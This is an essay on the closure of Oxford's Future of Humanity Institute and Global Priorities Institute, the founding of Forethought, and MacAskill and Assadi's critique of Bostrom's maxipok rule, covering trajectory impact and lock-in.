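Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the faculty had designed the freezes to throttle their work, and some suspected it of sabotaging a plan to move to the Faculty of Physics. Ough reports these as suspicions, but there is plenty of evidence that each side exasperated the other. The institute's administrators joked about a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails they had to read and write to get one small grant into their account after the funder and the university had both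 approved it. The faculty complained that staff used Gmail and travelled without risk assessments, and it paid the monthly charges on a SIM card that the institute had bought for a guest and forgotten to cancel. Sandberg later conceded that he and his colleagues had not put enough effort into university politics.

Another theory is that an email Bostrom wrote in 1996, when he was 23, contributed to the closure. In it he said that black people were less intelligent than white people. The email surfaced in January 2023. Bostrom published an apology, and the university suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought the apology sincere. Bostrom says the university told him, when he asked, that the affair had not influenced the closure. The email cannot have caused the freezes, which began more than two years before it surfaced, but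 it may have lost the institute goodwill at a bad time.

A more mundane explanation fits the record at least as well. The institute had grown larger than the faculty that housed it and employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers, so a humanities department was handling contracts and grants for biologists and computer scientists.

### The end of the Global Priorities Institute

In November 2024, Ough pointed out that the Global Priorities Institute had survived the same faculty's bureaucracy, and described it as less zany than Bostrom's institute and "more academically legible". It closed eight months later and gave no reason in its closing notice.

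When the Global Priorities Institute announced its new agendas, a forum user asked how it could take on more subjects while its budget seemed to be shrinking. The user noted that Open Philanthropy had recorded no new grant for a year and that the summer fellowship had not run. Vivalt replied in the same discussion on 1 December 2024. She agreed that funding was "not as free as it was previously" and that this called for some different decisions at the margin, but she warned against reading much into the dates of grants, which can fund activities many years ahead. She also denied that money had decided the fate of the fellowship. She said it took up a lot of researchers' time at one point in the year, and most of the benefit came from a few outstanding participants. Because doctoral students are around for years, the institute could run the fellowship less often and still reach most of the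 outstanding ones.

Vivalt also described the research moving to other universities. In economics and psychology the institute had only "stubs", and most of the work it supported took place elsewhere, helped by ideas, workshops and visits rather than money. She counted this as a success, but it weakens the case for funding a centre in Oxford. A funder with less to spend might have reasoned that way, though none has said so publicly.

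Vivalt was resigning for personal reasons, and Bales was to be acting director. Vivalt wrote about running the fellowship less often but did not suggest that the institute might close, so any link between tighter funding and the closure remains a guess.

### Where the people went

Bostrom resigned from Oxford after his institute closed, according to The Guardian's *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher*. Ough found several of Bostrom's former colleagues still working on related subjects in late 2024. Toby Ord had moved to the university's Oxford Martin School to work on AI governance. Sandberg had joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, Eric Drexler was still writing about AI strategy, and Stuart Armstrong had co-founded a company trying to build fundamentally safe AI. The institute's AI governance work had already become an independent organisation,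 the Centre for the Governance of AI.

The Global Priorities Institute named no successor to its fellowship, its workshops or its programme for economics graduates. It left its agendas online, along with a mailing list for news of any future project with the same mission. MacAskill is the only one of its founding philosophers whose next position is well documented, and he moved to it before the institute closed.

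### Forethought

In mid-2024, MacAskill, Max Dalton, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar started Forethought, a non-profit company in Oxford. They built it out of the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, which MacAskill had directed, and kept the name because they could not find one they liked better. Forethought described itself as an "AI macrostrategy research group", applying the older institute's term to a narrower subject. By October 2026 it had 13 staff, including nine researchers, and private donors funded it.

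Forethought's premise, according to its *About us* page, is that once AI can substitute for human researchers, a century's worth of technological progress will happen within years. Thorstad's doubts about the singularity apply only partly to this claim. Fitting a century of progress into a decade would require research to run ten times faster for ten years. A vast number of AI researchers might achieve that even if good ideas keep getting harder to find, although slow experiments would hold them back.

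MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse set out the programme in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025), arguing that such a burst of progress would raise many urgent problems besides controlling AI systems. On 3 August 2025, days after the Global Priorities Institute closed, MacAskill released *Better Futures*, a series of essays about improving the futures in which humanity survives. The series includes *No Easy Eutopia*, written with Moorhouse, and *Persistent Path-Dependence*.

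A typical paper from the Global Priorities Institute tested a premise that effective altruists relied on. Researchers at Forethought start from a forecast about AI and ask which decisions people will soon face because of it. Forethought usually puts reports on its own website, turns some of its work into academic papers, and keeps some in private documents. The EA Forum's page on Forethought lists three posts within three weeks in spring 2026, on the character of AI systems, tools for coordination, and AI's effects on how people reason. By contrast, Greaves and MacAskill waited six years for a publisher to bring out their main argument.

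To publish this quickly, Forethought gives up the kind of refereeing that found the gap in Greaves and MacAskill's examples of duty. Instead, colleagues comment on drafts, and readers, some of them very good critics, object after publication.

In *Donate*, Forethought claims that its research has fed into AI companies' plans, shaped 80,000 Hours' list of top problems and helped to start an investment fund focused on safety. The Global Priorities Institute's closing account includes no results of this kind. But Forethought makes these claims to raise money and does not name the companies, and 80,000 Hours is a friendly audience because MacAskill co-founded it.

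### Existential impact and trajectory impact

In January 2026, Forethought published a paper in which MacAskill and Assadi argue against maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. They begin by splitting the value of an action into two parts. Let $P_b$ be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe if someone wastes the time or money at her disposal, and $K_b$ the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid one. Let $P_x$ and $K_x$ be the same quantities if she takes action $x$ instead. If a future after a catastrophe is worth roughly nothing, the action's gain is $P_xK_x - P_bK_b$, which equals

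$$(P_x - P_b)\,K_b + P_x\,(K_x - K_b).$$

The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the odds of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. Under maxipok, people should consider only the first.

In their example of how this can go wrong, terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with engineered pathogens, and governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. Forming one would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also permanently entrench more authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. If the future without a world government is worth 1 when humanity survives, the existential impact is $(1 - 0.99) \times 1 = 0.01$ and the trajectory impact is $1 \times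 (0.95 - 1) = -0.05$. The total is $-0.04$, a loss of about 4% of the future's value, yet under maxipok the governments should form it.

The verdict depends on the size of the risk and on the danger being confined to one century. If the risk were above 5%, forming the government would be the better choice. If the 1% risk returned every century and only a world government could remove it, humanity's chance of surviving without one would be 95.1% after five centuries and 94.1% after six, so a danger lasting six centuries or more would justify the 5% loss. Thorstad's question of how long the period of danger lasts matters here as much as it did for the value of preventing extinction.

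### The assumption behind maxipok

A single example doesn't refute a rule of thumb, so MacAskill and Assadi looked for the assumption that would make maxipok reliable. Bostrom had supplied it when he wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if they vary continuously. MacAskill and Assadi call the sharp division Dichotomy. They define it as the claim that the difference human-originating intelligent life makes to the value of the universe almost certainly falls into one of two clusters, one near zero and one very high, and that no human action can move it outside them. If shifts within a cluster also matter little, trajectory impact is always small and maxipok follows. They considered three defences of Dichotomy.

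The first is convergence, the idea that perhaps any civilisation that is good enough will drift towards the best one. MacAskill and Assadi give the example of an immortal dictator who controls everything. He might learn what is right and not care, or he might avoid learning it. An economist could argue that a very rich civilisation will spend nearly all its wealth on moral goals, because even selfish people run out of things to want for themselves. But some selfish desires have no limit, such as the desire to be richer than everyone else when many people share it. Moral goals can also be mistaken, and a civilisation might fill the galaxy with temples to its god. In the forum discussion of the paper, one reader thought it underrated convergence, because people who want to do whatever is right should come to agree as they pool their evidence. The reader accepted that people with fixed causes,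 such as helping chickens or helping cows, would not be reconciled by any amount of evidence.

Another defence puts a ceiling on value. If a hundred billion happy, free people on an unspoilt Earth are already close to the best possible outcome, then nearly every future without a catastrophe is near the ceiling. The ceiling has to be in a narrow range, low enough for most futures to approach it but high enough that the present world has not already done so. Beckstead and Thomas had described other problems with ceilings, and MacAskill and Assadi add one about suffering. They imagine a future in which a solar system is full of beings in agony, and a technology that will either painlessly prevent that future or make it ten times larger. They find it plausible that a decision-maker should use the technology only if the chance of the larger outcome is below one in ten. (Their text attaches that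 limit to the chance of escape, apparently by a slip.) If so, badness grows with scale even though goodness does not. Roughly $10^{22}$ star systems are within reach, so even a tiny chance that someone fills them all with suffering would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. Anyone who accepts that has a reason to promote extinction, which is the opposite of maxipok.

The last defence is that the best use of resources is so much better than nearly all others that any future without it is worth almost nothing by comparison. The evidence comes mainly from human experience. In one survey, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. But sensations of light, sound and weight grow only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasant feelings may do the same. Most people also seem to prefer ten years as good as their best moments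 to three days of the best possible experience followed by a neutral decade. Three days is about a thousandth of ten years, so this suggests that the best possible experience is less than about a thousand times better than the best people have now. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic, partly because evolution did not shape humans to feel as much joy as possible.

### Divided resources and uncertain values

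MacAskill and Assadi's strongest argument works even if the best use of resources is vastly better than the rest. Different groups might settle different parts of space, and only some might use their share well. The future could have any value between nothing and the maximum, depending on how much territory the groups that use it well hold.

For example, suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and that if it does, the groups with the best values will control 30% of resources and the other groups will produce nothing of value. Raising the best groups' share by one percentage point adds $0.8 \times 0.01 = 0.008$ to the expected value of the future, measured as a fraction of the best possible future. Raising the chance of avoiding catastrophe by one point adds only 0.003, so that chance would have to rise by about 2.7 points to do as much good. This calculation does not show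 which change is easier to bring about.

The size of the groups matters too. A forum reader pointed out that if a huge number of groups divide up space, their good and bad choices will average out and the total will be hard to change. Surviving until the division would then be most of what matters, as maxipok implies. MacAskill and Assadi's argument is most persuasive if a few large powers claim nearly everything.

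MacAskill and Assadi also argue from uncertainty. Someone who gives some credence to two sharp clusters and some to a continuous range should expect a mixture, which is not sharply divided. The argument could fail if much more is at stake when Dichotomy is true, because those possibilities would dominate the average. Whether more is at stake depends on how one compares value across moral theories, and philosophers disagree about that. On some methods, the theory that the best use of resources is a thousand times better than the rest raises the stakes. But the same methods give still more weight to a theory on which it is 100,000 times better, and so on without end. They take this as a sign that those methods are fanatical.

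### Lock-in

Lock-in is an event after which certain values, institutions or distributions of power become effectively permanent. The effects of most reforms fade, so trajectory impact matters enormously only if lock-in can happen. MacAskill and Assadi describe two mechanisms. An AI that enforced a constitution, much like the AI-run regime in Greaves and MacAskill's entrenchment scenario, could store backups in many places and compare itself with an earlier version to check that its goals had not changed. Space settlement could also cause lock-in if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, since whoever first claimed a system would keep it. In Tarsney's terms, both mechanisms would lower the rate at which later events cancel a change in institutions almost to the rate for extinction.

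Earlier events could matter by leading to later ones. A dictator who secures power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and have advanced AI before those run out. MacAskill and Assadi judge lock-in this century to be at least as likely as extinction, but they give no calculation. One reader doubted that even an AI dictatorship would be stable, because a system that keeps learning might come to understand its goals differently, and one that sometimes acts at random might lose its hold on power.

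Someone who denies that lock-in is possible must also revise maxipok. If tyrannies also fade, only extinction has permanent effects, and the rule becomes to maximise the chance that a civilisation descended from humanity survives. Work on AI alignment would then lose its priority, because a civilisation of machines would count as survival, as it did in the forum's 2025 debate.

A different reply is that maxipok already covers harmful lock-ins. A forum reader argued that most lock-ins that would move humanity away from the best outcomes would leave it with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had. They would then be existential catastrophes, which anyone following maxipok would already be trying to prevent. The reader also objected that maxipok is a heuristic, which can be more or less useful but not false, and that MacAskill and Assadi had refuted a much stronger claim than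 many of its supporters accepted. Their precise version of maxipok is that, in the highest-stakes decisions, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best at reducing existential risk.

The paper contains an answer to the first point. MacAskill and Assadi ask why anyone should care only about drastic losses, and their example is a world government that destroys 5% of the future's value, far too little to count as a catastrophe. The reader accepted that a universe split evenly between a good civilisation and a worthless one would also be an exception. Such a split would lose half of the future's value, the same expected loss as a 50% risk of extinction. Nobody knows how common such exceptions will be, because that depends on how power and territory end up divided.

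The reader has the better case on the second point, because showing that some action beats maxipok does not give a funder a more reliable rule. Another reader noted that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions should become permanent.

MacAskill and Assadi propose instead to avoid bad lock-ins and improve any that happen. To delay lock-ins, governments could write treaties that lapse unless renewed, temporarily ban claims to resources in space, or agree to slow the development of advanced AI. To improve them, people could spread power over AI among several countries and companies, or encourage moral reflection before anything becomes permanent. MacAskill and Assadi suggest prioritizing "grand challenges", where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%.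 The world-government decision easily meets this threshold, at 4%. Ord estimates the existential risk from nuclear war at 0.1%, which would only just meet the threshold even if good decisions could remove all of the risk.

### A return to macrostrategy

The paper's subject is plainly macrostrategy, and its methods came largely from the kind of philosophy done at the Global Priorities Institute. MacAskill and Assadi define a vague rule precisely, identify the assumption it needs, and test that assumption against several theories of value. They cite Beckstead and Thomas on tiny probabilities and Greaves on definitions of existential catastrophe. The people overlap as well. MacAskill and Assadi thank Greaves, Tarsney and Ord for comments, and Trammell for prompting them to return to the project after many years.

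Most of Forethought's output looks more like the older institute's, with short pieces on neglected questions for readers who might act on them. But Forethought concentrates on the transition to advanced AI and what might follow, while Bostrom's institute also worked on pandemics, human enhancement and extraterrestrial life.

The older macrostrategy's weakness has also returned. Greaves and MacAskill guessed what $100 would do for AI safety, but MacAskill and Assadi make no such estimate for a treaty that lapses or a ban on space claims. Their formula implies that $1 billion spent on better lock-ins would have to raise the expected value of the futures in which humanity avoids catastrophe by about 0.001% to match Greaves and MacAskill's guess about AI safety. That is a small increase, but a funder would also need some reason to think the effect was positive, since a treaty that lapses might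 let a wiser generation correct a mistake or let a would-be dictator remove a safeguard.
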